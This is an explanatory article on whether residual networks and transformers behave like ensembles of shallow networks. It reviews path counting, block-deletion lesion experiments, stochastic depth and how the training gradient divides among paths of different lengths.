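# Effective path length: do residual networks and transformers behave like ensembles of shallow networks?

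## What is a path through a residual network?

In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input, whereas a layer in an ordinary network passes on only its result. The addition lets a signal bypass any layer, so it can reach the output through all the layers, some of them, or none. The network therefore amounts to a collection of paths of different lengths. Effective path length is the length of the paths that account for most of what the network does by some stated measure, such as the gradient during training or the output afterwards. If a network of a hundred layers relied mainly on paths through ten layers, it would effectively be much shallower than its layer count implies.

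Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual networks (ResNets) in 2015 as a way to train very deep image classifiers. Plain networks tended to get worse when they had too many layers, whereas ResNets worked well at 110 layers and could still be trained at 1,202. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that a single ResNet is already something like a large ensemble of shallower networks. This differed from the obvious explanation, that depth itself had improved the results. They based their interpretation partly on the finding that their trained ResNets lost very little accuracy when they deleted a block. An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately and whose answers they average.

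A ResNet is not exactly like an ensemble because, as Dherin and Munn (2025) point out in *On residual network depth*, its paths share parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while each member of a true ensemble has its own. The question is still relevant beyond image classifiers because transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are residual networks too.

### Three blocks, eight paths

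The unit of a ResNet is the residual block, or module. Block number i computes

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ₋₁ is the array of numbers that arrives at the block and fᵢ is whatever the block does to it. In the networks that Veit and colleagues studied, fᵢ runs through the same three steps twice: batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers; a function known as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero; and a convolution, which slides small filters across the image. The bare yᵢ₋₁ in the formula is the skip connection. It hands the input on unchanged. (A few blocks also shrink the image, and there the skip connection has to include a simple projection so that the sizes match. This makes no difference to the counting.)

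In a plain three-layer network the output is f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), and the input has exactly one way through. For three residual blocks, Veit and colleagues start from the last formula and substitute the earlier ones into it, one block at a time:

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The input y₀ occurs eight times in the last line, and each occurrence starts one path. The first y₀ is not inside any f, so its path skips all three blocks. The y₀ inside f₁ and f₃ but not f₂ starts a path that enters block 1, skips block 2 and enters block 3. Veit and colleagues call this way of writing the network the unravelled view. They label each path with one digit per block, 1 for entering the block and 0 for skipping it, so the path through blocks 1 and 3 is 101.

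A path can go through each block's residual branch or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. A ResNet with 54 blocks has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. Each block lies on exactly half of them, so the paths are far from being separate models. The input to block i is a mixture built from all 2ⁱ⁻¹ paths through the blocks before it.

One can also unravel a plain network into a vast number of paths by following individual neurons instead of whole layers, as Veit and colleagues acknowledge. These paths all have the same length, because a plain network has no skip connections to make the lengths differ.

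### How long the paths are

The length of a path is the number of blocks it enters. A network with n blocks has C(n, k), or "n choose k", paths of length k, because there is one path for each choice of k blocks to enter. A network with three blocks has one path of length zero, three of length one, three of length two and one of length three.

Choosing a path uniformly at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each block to decide whether the path goes through it. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. In the 54-block network, the mean is 27 and the standard deviation is about 3.7. One path goes through all 54 blocks and 54 go through only one, but nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ paths, about one in nine, go through exactly 27. More than 95% of all paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

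Adding depth makes the typical path longer and the spread of path lengths smaller relative to the depth. The 1,202-layer ResNet has 600 blocks, so its path lengths have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of only about 12. A path of 30 blocks, a tenth of the typical length, is therefore extremely rare. By itself, the binomial count implies that a typical path passes through half the blocks, which doesn't support the idea that ResNets are shallow. Any argument that they are shallower than that must rest on how much each path contributes.

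Dherin and Munn arrive at much the same counts by putting a scaling factor λ in front of every fᵢ and expanding the network in powers of λ. The expansion has at least C(n, k) terms at order k, and the total number of terms grows as 2ⁿ. They argue that adding up so many terms can make the output of a deep network blow up unless something keeps the terms small, and that this is why very deep networks have historically needed normalisation layers.

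### Paths through a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then adds to that vector. Each layer has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) sublayer. The attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel, each copying information from the vectors at other positions in the text to the current one. The MLP sublayer transforms the vector at each position separately. Both sublayers compute y = x + f(x), so each is a residual block as defined above.

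The running sum that passes up through the stack is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small transformers at Anthropic. At any point the stream equals the original embedding plus the output of every sublayer so far. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares this to a simple program in which each step sets some variables and all later steps can read them. At the top of the stack, the unembedding matrix converts the final sum into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a last step turns these into probabilities.

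Because the heads of one layer work in parallel and add their results to the stream, a path can go through any one of them or skip them all. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) works through a simple model with two layers, one head in each, no MLPs, and each head reduced to a fixed matrix. This model has four paths. One runs directly from embedding to unembedding, and two go through one head each. The fourth goes through both heads, so the head in layer 2 takes the output of the head in layer 1 as part of its input. Elhage and colleagues treat such a pair as a unit in its own right, called a virtual attention head. They also note that the number of single heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of two-head combinations grows with its square and the number of three-head combinations with its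 cube.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, give the general formula. They number the heads in a layer from 1 to H and let 0 stand for skipping the layer, so that a path is a list of L such numbers, one per layer. A path of length k can choose its layers in C(L, k) ways and then has H heads to choose from in each of them, which makes

C(L, k) · Hᵏ

paths of length k and (H + 1)ᴸ in all. Without skip connections there would be Hᴸ paths, every one of length L.

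A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, if we leave out the MLPs. At each layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives it 13 options. About 38% of the paths go through all 12 layers and another 38% go through 11, and the average path goes through 11.1. There is one direct path, which skips every layer, while 144 paths go through a single head and 9,504 go through two. Together, these short paths make up about 4 in every 10 billion.

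A transformer's paths therefore cluster close to the full depth, whereas a ResNet's cluster around half the depth, so by count alone a transformer favours long paths. Dong and colleagues plotted the distribution for six transformers and found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had the one most concentrated on long paths. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads each, and its average path skips about one layer. DistilBERT and MobileBERT, two models designed to be small, had some of the most varied path lengths.

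Dong and colleagues conjectured that models dominated by long paths use their size less efficiently. They had other grounds for this, since long attention paths carried little useful information in their experiments. The counts would be poor grounds taken alone, because they depend so much on what one decides to count. The 12-layer model looks quite different under three equally legitimate conventions:

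| Unit counted | Paths | Longest path | Average length | Share of paths at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 4,096 | 12 | 6 | 0.02% |
| Attention and MLP sublayers | 16.8 million | 24 | 12 | 0.000006% |
| Attention heads, MLPs left out | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 12 | 11.1 | 38% |

A path length means little unless its unit is stated. If each of the 12 attention sublayers counts as one unit, the average path enters 6 of them, but if the sublayers are split into their heads, it enters 11. The split doesn't change what the model computes, because the heads' outputs are simply added together. Similarly, the typical path in the 110-layer ResNet of Veit and colleagues is about 55 layers long, or 27 blocks, since each block holds two layers.

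### Number, gradient and output

The number of paths of each length depends only on the architecture, so it can be calculated before training and is the same for good and bad models that share an architecture. People who ask whether a network is "really" shallow usually want to know about its gradient or its output, and discussions often confuse these two questions with each other and with the path count.

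The gradient is the set of derivatives that training uses to decide how to change each parameter. Training computes it by working backwards from the output and multiplying together one factor per block. For a residual block the factor is 1 + fᵢ′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and fᵢ′ is the derivative of fᵢ. Multiplying out n such factors gives 2ⁿ terms, one for each path, which add up exactly to the original product. The terms can differ greatly in size. If every block on a path halved the gradient, a path of 27 blocks would deliver less than a hundred-millionth of the gradient delivered by the path that skips every block. As *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) explains, the total gradient from paths of a given length is the number of those paths times their average gradient. A length with few paths can therefore contribute more than a length with many.

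The gradient does not show how much of the output comes from paths of each length. It describes how the error would respond to a small change, whereas the output is the sum that the finished model produces. The output is also harder to divide among paths. In the three-block expansion above, y₃ is a sum of only four terms, and the remaining occurrences of y₀ are inside f₂ and f₃. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that all 2ⁿ paths make separate contributions when every f is linear, but in a working network the functions f are not linear.

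The word "effective" has a different meaning for each of these questions. For Veit and colleagues, the effective paths are the ones whose lengths account for almost all of the gradient. Dong and colleagues measure "path effectiveness" from the output of a trained transformer. They add up the results of a random sample of paths of one length, discard everything else, and test how accurately that sum performs the task. Studies of language models more often use the term "effective depth" for a number of layers, usually the number that measurably feed later computation, and they measure it in different ways. A network could have short effective paths in the gradient sense and still need most of its layers.

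Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use "effective depth" in another sense, for a measure of how similar the residual stream is across layers. They score the similarity between every pair of layers from 0 to 1, average the scores for each distance between layers, and combine the averages into one number, which equals 1 if all the states are alike and L if they are all unrelated. The values for sixteen language models were strikingly low. Those with at least 7 billion parameters have 32 to 64 layers, but their values ranged from 1.15 to 2.30.

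Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that such a model uses about two of its layers. The stream is a running sum, so the states after layers 19 and 20 have nineteen layer outputs in common and are bound to be similar. Even in an idealised network of L layers whose outputs don't overlap, the measure equals 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers and below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell 20 to 44% below this reference value. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to layers with similar outputs, and do not take it as evidence that any layer is idle.

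## What happens when layers of a trained ResNet are removed?

To test directly whether a trained network needs a particular layer, researchers remove it, leave everything else unchanged and count the extra mistakes. Measuring how similar the layers' states are cannot show this. The test is called a lesion experiment, a term borrowed from brain research. *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), an earlier version of a paper published under a less bold title, reported three such experiments on ResNets: deleting single blocks, deleting up to twenty blocks at once, and swapping blocks around. Researchers have since run lesion experiments on language models too.

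### Deleting one block

Their main network was a ResNet with 110 layers in 54 blocks. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, using the usual procedure, which did not prepare the network for missing blocks. Then, for each block in turn, they removed only that block's fᵢ, leaving its skip connection, and measured the error on the test images.

For comparison, they trained a plain 15-layer network in the style of VGG, a 2014 design without skip connections. They gave every layer 128 filters so that the layers on either side of a removed layer would still fit together.

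Deleting any single layer from the VGG network raised its error to about 90%, which is chance level with ten classes, while deleting a block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. Veit and colleagues got similar results with a 200-layer, 66-block ResNet on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

Veit et al. (2016) count paths to explain why deleting a layer hurts a VGG network far more than deleting a block hurts a ResNet. Deleting a layer breaks the VGG network's only path, but deleting a ResNet block leaves intact the half of the paths that skip it.

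The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which shrink the image and increase the number of filters. Deleting one of these hurt performance slightly but visibly on CIFAR-10 and more on ImageNet, probably because the blocks after it work on features that it introduced, and a projection alone is a poor substitute for them. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, discuss these results alongside similar ones for highway networks, an earlier design with skip connections. They point out that early layers also mattered more than most, though the damaged networks always did far better than chance.

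The path count does not predict any of these exceptions. Each deletion removes the same number of paths, so if only the count mattered, all 54 deletions would do equal harm.

### Deleting many blocks

An ensemble usually gets worse gradually as its members are removed. Veit and colleagues reasoned that if the paths of a ResNet behave like the members of an ensemble, deleting more blocks should raise its error smoothly. They deleted between 1 and 20 randomly chosen blocks, and the error rose smoothly.

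Veit and colleagues report that removing 10 blocks raised the error from 6.10% to around 20%, or from about 600 to about 2,000 mistakes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They write that performance "only drops slightly" up to this point, but few people would call a tripled error slight, even though it is still far below the 9,000 mistakes expected from guessing. They describe the drop at 20 deletions as severe.

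The ten deletions raised the error by about 1.4 percentage points each on average, although a single deletion usually had no noticeable effect. Part of the gap may come from random draws that included a downsampling block. The rest suggests that the damage compounds, because a block can still work well when its input is slightly altered but works less well when several of the blocks before it are missing.

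Veit and colleagues account for the pattern with a formula for the paths that survive. A path survives if it enters none of the deleted blocks. After d deletions, a path of length x has only n − d blocks to choose from instead of n, so the surviving fraction is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

For n = 54, d = 10 and x = 5, this comes to

(44/54) × (43/53) × (42/52) × (41/51) × (40/50) ≈ 0.34

Each factor is the probability that one more block on the path was not deleted. A longer path has more factors, so it is less likely to remain intact.

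| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 (the average length) | 50% | 0.04% | 0.0000003% |
| All paths together | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The bottom row is simpler than the others because each deletion halves the total number of paths. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or one in 1,024. Veit and colleagues give the right number of remaining paths but mistakenly describe it as a factor of roughly 10⁻⁶, which is the factor for 20 deletions.

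They argue that deletion mostly destroys long paths, which matter little. In their gradient measurements, almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, and many of these survive ten deletions. The formula is correct and shows that short paths are much more likely to survive than long ones, but two things weaken the inference that this explains the error curve.

Saying that "many" paths survive is generous. A third of the paths of length 5 survive, but only one in twelve of those of length 11, the middle of the range. The range also comes from the gradient, whereas a lesion changes the output, and the same path lengths may not matter for both.

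The other difficulty is that the path count implies the network should be more robust than it is. Nearly 8 billion paths of length 11 are still intact after ten deletions. If these were separate models whose answers the network averaged, losing even 92% of them at random would hardly move the average, and the error should have stayed near 6%. It tripled because the paths share blocks. Deleting a block removes every path through it, along with whatever that block alone contributed, and the surviving paths cannot make up for that, however many there are.

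### Swapping blocks

In the remaining experiment, Veit and colleagues kept all the blocks but changed their order. They swapped random pairs of blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same dimensions, leaving out the downsampling blocks.

Swapping two blocks destroys some paths and creates others that the network never used in training. If the blocks are adjacent, only the quarter of paths that enter both of them change, because a path that enters only one still runs through the same functions in the same order. Swapping blocks that are further apart changes more paths.

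Veit and colleagues measured the disorder with the Kendall tau rank correlation, which checks whether each pair of blocks is still in its original order. It equals 1 if all pairs are, and −1 if the whole sequence is reversed. The error again rose smoothly as the correlation fell. They found this surprising because it means that the blocks of a trained network can be reordered to some extent without breaking it.

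The rearrangement was fairly mild. The correlation fell from 1 to 0.84, where only 8% of pairs are in the wrong order. As Greff and colleagues note, all the swaps took place within a stage, a run of blocks that work at the same image size. The 110-layer network has three stages of 18 blocks each, and no block from the last stage, which handles 8 × 8 grids of features, ever moved in front of one from the first, which handles 32 × 32 grids. The experiment shows that blocks within a stage are partly interchangeable. It gives little evidence about whether the network needs its stages in order, which can't be tested directly because the stages have different dimensions.

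### Networks trained with blocks missing

Shortly before the lesion study, *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that lesions the network during training. For each mini-batch, the small group of images used for a single update, the method switches off a random set of blocks and trains the rest. All the blocks are active at test time.

The chance that block l of L stays on during a given update falls in a straight line with depth:

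p_l = 1 − (l/L)(1 − p_L)

Huang and colleagues set p_L, the probability of keeping the last block during training, to 0.5. They kept early blocks more often because later blocks rely on the simple features that early ones extract. On average, about 40 of 54 blocks were active in each update. At test time, they multiplied each block's output by p_l to account for the fraction of training in which that block was active.

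This scheme almost never trains the whole network at once. The chance that all 54 blocks are on in the same update is about one in 22 million, and a run of 500 passes through the data in batches of 128 has only about 176,000 updates. Even so, the complete 110-layer network reached an error of 5.25% on CIFAR-10, against 6.41% with ordinary training. At 1,202 layers, stochastic depth lowered the error from 6.67% to 4.91%. But on ImageNet, a 152-layer network ended at 21.98% with the method and 21.78% without it, after equally many passes through the data.

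Huang and colleagues suggest that stochastic depth implicitly trains an ensemble. Each update picks one of 2⁵⁴ possible networks that share parameters, and the test network approximates a combination of them. Veit and colleagues call such networks "ensembles by training" and argue that ordinary ResNets are ensembles "by construction", because of their architecture alone.

Veit and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth. It was only slightly more resilient than one trained normally, and the improvement seemed limited to the downsampling blocks. They concluded that ordinary ResNets already don't depend on individual blocks, so there was little for stochastic depth to improve.

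Removing a single block barely reduces the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet, so stochastic depth can make little difference there. It matters more when many blocks are removed. In *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025) wanted small devices to be able to skip blocks when short of time or energy. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without stochastic depth, and compared how accuracy fell over 500 choices of blocks to skip. On average, the network trained with stochastic depth lost much less accuracy. Ordinary training therefore leaves blocks more dependent on one another than the architecture requires, though this only shows when several are removed at once.

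The choice of which blocks to remove also matters. Korol and colleagues deleted each block on its own, ranked the blocks by how much accuracy fell, and then skipped the least important ones first, always keeping the first block of each stage. In the network trained with stochastic depth, skipping 20 blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.23%, and skipping 36 reduced it by about 10%.

This is far from the severe drop that Veit and colleagues saw at 20 deletions, but the training and the choice of blocks both differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. Korol and colleagues also ranked the blocks on the same test images they used to report accuracy, which probably inflates the figures a little.

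*BlockDrop* (2017) offers another reason why error rose in the original experiment. Veit and colleagues deleted the same blocks for every image, but the best blocks to drop may differ from image to image. This is plausible, and it would mean that random deletion overstates how many blocks any one image needs. The results of Korol and colleagues limit how much this can explain, since a single fixed list of 20 blocks worked nearly as well for all images as the full network. That network had been trained to run with blocks missing, though, and an ordinary one may lose more accuracy.

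### Does a smooth decline prove an ensemble?

In the published anonymous reviews of the NIPS 2016 paper by Veit and colleagues, several reviewers liked the experiments much better than the conclusion. One gave a simpler explanation: if each block adds only a small amount compared with the total, removing one changes the total slightly and removing ten changes it more, so the error will rise smoothly whether or not the network behaves like an ensemble. The reviewer also reported checking that the outputs of individual blocks were small in deep ResNets. Greff and colleagues also explain the lesion results by small steps, with the blocks of a stage gradually refining one shared estimate.

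The same reviewer raised the possibility of an echo chamber, an ensemble whose members all make the same predictions. Such an ensemble would still perform very well after layers are deleted, but it would be useless, because averaging models helps when they make different mistakes. A lesion experiment cannot distinguish this case from a useful ensemble.

In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) deleted single blocks from four kinds of residual network and measured the size of each block's output relative to its input. In a 110-layer ResNet and a "wide" one with 12 blocks and many more filters, no single deletion had a drastic effect, in line with the earlier results.

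The other two networks were built for the study. One had 10 blocks that all worked at the same image size, and the other had 30 blocks in three groups, with a simple averaging step between groups to shrink the image. In both, deleting the first block was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later ones had very little effect. The size measurements matched this pattern, with the first few blocks making large changes to their input, up to twice its size, and the later ones changing it much less.

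All four networks have skip connections, and in all four a deletion leaves half the paths intact. In the 30-block network, over 500 million paths remained, but they did not prevent the damage. The size of a block's contribution predicted the damage, but the number of paths did not. Jastrzębski and colleagues think the difference lies in the layers outside the blocks. The 110-layer and wide networks have extra convolutions between stages that can make large changes to the image, whereas in the two special networks the first blocks have to make those changes.

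The 2025 results of Korol and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they skipped 37 of the 54 blocks, accuracy differed by 49.61 percentage points between the best and worst choices of which blocks to skip, even though every choice leaves 2¹⁷ (131,072) paths.

The original experiment has a weakness, because each deletion removes a block and also halves the number of paths. The smooth error curve therefore fits two explanations equally well: error could rise because there are fewer paths or because there are fewer blocks. Separating the two requires holding the number of paths constant while varying the blocks, and when researchers have done this, the number of paths has not been what mattered.

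Some of the disagreement is about what "ensemble" means. A reviewer complained that Veit and colleagues never defined the term, and guessed that they meant a simple combination of models, any subset of which would also make a reasonable ensemble. A ResNet does not meet that definition, because some sets of 17 blocks perform much worse than others. The reviewer advised them to claim only that ResNets "behave like" ensembles, and the published title uses that wording.

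In the published version, Veit and colleagues describe ResNets as behaving like ensembles, in that performance varies smoothly with the number of valid paths, but they don't claim that ResNets are ensembles in the strict sense. The lesion experiments support the ensemble-like description for random deletions, on average, in standard ResNets.

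## Which paths carry the gradient during training?

Lesion experiments test a trained network, but Veit and colleagues' main argument for calling ResNets shallow is about training. They measured how much gradient reaches the input along paths of each length and found that nearly all of it came along short ones. In a plain network, the gradient has to pass back through every layer. If each layer shrinks it, the early layers receive almost nothing and barely learn, which is the vanishing gradient problem. Veit and colleagues concluded that ResNets avoid this problem by giving the gradient short paths rather than by preserving it over their full depth.

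### Splitting the gradient exactly

As explained earlier, the gradient splits into one term per path because each residual block multiplies it by 1 + fᵢ′. In a real network that factor is a matrix, I + Jᵢ. Here I is the identity matrix and Jᵢ is the Jacobian of fᵢ, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output of fᵢ for a small change in each input. The gradient of the training error E at the network's input is

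∂E/∂y₀ = ∂E/∂yₙ · (I + Jₙ) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

With two blocks, the product multiplies out to I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁, one term for each of the four paths. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, that the gradient at any layer is the sum of the gradients along all the paths between that layer and the output. The result is exact even though the blocks are nonlinear, because each Jᵢ is a fixed matrix once the network has processed an image, and a product of sums of matrices always multiplies out term by term.

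The terms are still not the gradients of separate shallow networks, because each Jᵢ depends on the input that block i received when the whole network ran. The path that enters only block 40 has a single Jacobian in its term, but that Jacobian is evaluated at a state that blocks 1 to 39 helped produce. Deleting those blocks would therefore change the gradient along this path.

### Sampling one path at a time

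The gradient has 2⁵⁴ terms, too many to compute one by one, so Veit and colleagues sampled paths from their trained 54-block network. They ran a batch of training images forward with every block active. For the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through fᵢ at those blocks and only through the skip connection at all the others. This gave them the gradient at the input along a single path of length k, and they recorded its norm (its overall size). They took 1,000 such measurements for each length.

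The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially as the paths got longer. Veit and colleagues then multiplied the average norm at each length by the number of paths of that length to estimate those paths' combined contribution to the gradient. Almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all the paths in the network. Paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed nothing noticeable.

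### Where the range comes from

Veit and colleagues report the range without deriving it. The calculation that follows is not from their paper, but it reproduces their result from a single number. Suppose that passing through any block multiplies the norm of the gradient by the same average factor r, the gain, and that the skip connection leaves it unchanged. A path of length l then carries rˡ times as much as the direct path, and all the paths of length l together carry

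C(n, l) · rˡ

The sum of this over all lengths is (1 + r)ⁿ. Dividing by that total gives each length's share, which again follows a binomial distribution, but with success probability r/(1 + r) instead of ½. The shares are the same as if a path went through each block independently with that probability.

With r = ¼, the probability is one in five. For 54 blocks, the mean length is then 10.8 and the standard deviation is 2.9, and 97% of the total falls between 5 and 17 blocks. Because r was a free parameter, the match in the middle of the range proves nothing. The width also matches, which is a better test because r was already fixed.

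A result in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) also makes a gain of about a quarter plausible. Before training starts, batch normalisation shrinks the residual branch of block l by a factor of about √l relative to the skip connection, for both the signal and the gradient. The average of 1/√l over 54 blocks is 0.25. The comparison is rough because their derivation is for untrained networks with one layer per block.

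As the gain approaches 1, the distribution approaches the plain path count, centred on half the depth. If the gain stays at ¼ while the network gets deeper, the mean length grows in proportion to the depth, so the effective paths of a 600-block network would be about 120 blocks long. For path length to stay below a fixed limit, the gain would have to fall as depth increases.

The gradient measured at the input travels the farthest. The gradient for the weights of block 30 passes back through only the 24 blocks above it, and with r = ¼ its mean path is about 5 blocks long. The last block gets its gradient directly from the output layer.

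### Adding sizes or adding gradients

Multiplying the average norm by the number of paths gives the norm of the total gradient only if all the path gradients point in the same direction. Otherwise, the norm of the total can be far smaller. For example, a person who takes a hundred one-metre steps in random directions typically ends up only about ten metres from the start.

If the path gradients have unrelated directions, their squared norms add instead. The weight of a path becomes r²ˡ, and the success probability becomes r²/(1 + r²), which is one in seventeen for r = ¼. This changes the picture a good deal for the same network and the same measured norms:

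| 54 blocks, gain ¼ | All path gradients aligned | Directions unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a path of length l | rˡ | r²ˡ |
| Mean length | 10.8 blocks | 3.2 blocks |
| Two standard deviations either side | 5 to 17 blocks | 0 to 6 blocks |
| Share from paths of at most 4 blocks | 1% | 79% |
| Gradient at the input, relative to the direct path alone | 171,000 times | 5 times |

The last row is a reason to doubt the first column. If all the path gradients lined up, the gradient would grow by a quarter at every block and be 171,000 times larger at the input than at the output. Such a network would be very hard to train, but the 110-layer ResNet trains without trouble.

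There is a theoretical reason to prefer the second column for untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) also write gradients as sums over paths, at the level of single neurons, and compute their variance by counting paths. Any two paths differ in at least one weight, so when the weights are random and centred on zero, the paths' contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add. Training could make the contributions reinforce or cancel each other, so the argument does not settle the question for trained networks.

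Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, get around the problem of direction with an upper bound. If no block can stretch any vector by more than a factor p, then the paths that enter β or more of the B blocks contribute at most

C(B, β)·p^β + C(B, β+1)·p^(β+1) + … + C(B, B)·p^B

times the norm of the gradient at the output. This holds whatever the directions are. For 54 blocks with p = ¼, all the paths of 26 blocks or more add up to at most 0.6 times that norm, so the very long paths would be negligible even if they were perfectly aligned. But p is the most that a block can stretch any vector, whereas r is an average over the gradients that actually occur, and the maximum can be much larger. The sampling experiment measured the average and therefore cannot supply p.

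The finding that long paths carry little gradient holds under this test, but the lower end of the range does not. That lower end depends on adding the norms of the path gradients. If the gradients' directions are unrelated, most of the gradient comes from paths shorter than 5 blocks.

### Training with short paths only

Veit and colleagues checked their result by training a new network from scratch, using a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch. This limited paths to 23 blocks, with an average length of 11.5, close to the middle of the effective range. The network reached an error of 5.96% on CIFAR-10, against 6.10% for the full model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The method was a form of stochastic depth that dropped more blocks than the original, which kept about 40 active on average.

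The result is good evidence that training does not need long paths, but weaker evidence for the range of 5 to 17 blocks. Veit and colleagues matched the number of paths of each length in the 23-block networks to the amount of gradient at each length in the full network. By their own method, though, short paths carry more gradient than their number suggests. With a gain of ¼, the gradient in a 23-block network would come from paths with a mean length of 4.6 blocks, while the mean length of all its paths is 11.5. The retrained network may therefore have learned mostly from paths shorter than those the experiment was meant to test.

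The retraining also shortened the forward pass along with the backward pass. Fagnou and colleagues later ran an experiment that changes only the backward pass. Their aim was speed, because ordinary backpropagation has to go through the blocks one after another. Their method, Highway backpropagation, works in rounds:

- It first sends the gradient at the output straight down the skip connections, so that every block receives it at once. This covers the paths of length zero.
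- In each further round, it passes the current estimates back through all the residual branches in parallel and adds up the results along the skip connections. This extends the sum to paths that enter one more block.

After k rounds, each block has the exact sum of the gradients along all paths that enter at most k blocks. In a 54-block network, this sum is the full gradient after 54 rounds.

With the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Fagnou and colleagues matched ordinary backpropagation after four rounds. This result is hard to explain if the path gradients are aligned, because paths of at most four blocks would then carry about 1% of the gradient at the input. If the gradients' directions are unrelated, the same paths account for 79% of the squared norm. The experiment therefore supports the view that short paths dominate, and suggests that the effective ones are shorter than Veit and colleagues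 estimated.

A network can learn from a poor gradient, though, so matching accuracy does not prove that the estimate was close. With no rounds, each block received only the gradient from the direct path, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 still reached about 85%. Fagnou and colleagues compare this case to boosting, which sums many small models, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

Fagnou and colleagues also compared the estimates directly with the true gradient. The direct path's contribution to the total norm stayed high throughout training, whereas it would make up about six millionths of the gradient at the input if all the path gradients were aligned. The comparison is loose because they measured the gradients of the weights in every layer rather than the gradient at the input, but the choice of layer can't easily explain such a large gap.

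### Other networks and later stages of training

Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, repeated the gradient measurement on ResNets with 101, 110 and 152 layers and again found much smaller gradients on long paths. In one of their own shallower, wider networks, the gradients were more similar across path lengths. How fast gradients shrink with path length therefore depends on the particular network, not just on whether it has skip connections.

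"Wider or Deeper: Revisiting the ResNet Model for Visual Recognition" argues that if the gradient can get through only about seventeen blocks, any further blocks leave the network "over-deepened", with parts that no longer train together. The paper's own network, with exactly seventeen residual blocks, outperformed the 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet. It was also much wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, and the number seventeen came from the original measurement, which used a different network and a much smaller image set.

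The range of path lengths that carry the gradient may also change during training. Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Littwin and Wolf that ResNets are virtual ensembles whose depth grows during training. Similarly, Fagnou and colleagues needed more rounds to get close to the true gradient late in training, and the contributions shifted towards longer paths. They attribute this to blocks learning separately at first, through the skip connections, and then depending on one another once the earlier blocks produce useful features. The shift was smallest in the transformers. By this account, the range Veit and colleagues found by sampling a trained network describes the end of training, and the paths would have been even shorter at the beginning.

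Philipp and colleagues found a different pattern in plain networks of 51 layers. To apply the idea of paths to a network without skip connections, they write each layer as its initial function plus the change it learns in training. A path then goes through either the initial function or the learned change at each layer. To define effective depth, they compare two hypothetical training runs, one with the full gradient and one without any gradient term that contains λ or more learned changes. The effective depth is one more than the largest λ for which some layer's final weights differ between the two runs by more than a chosen threshold.

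Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, so they estimated it by adding the sizes of the terms as if all the terms were aligned. They expect the estimate to be too high. The estimate rose most sharply at the start of training and then hardly changed, although the error was still falling. Surprised, they took this to mean that layers adapt to one another in large groups early on, and that later training tunes them more or less independently.

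The two findings do not directly conflict. Fagnou and colleagues looked at the gradient at each moment, whereas Philipp and colleagues' measure accumulates over all the updates so far. Philipp and colleagues reduced the size of the updates several times during training, and smaller updates add little to a running total. They also point out other oddities in their measure. For example, a network made only of linear layers can have a large effective depth, although a single layer could compute exactly the same function.

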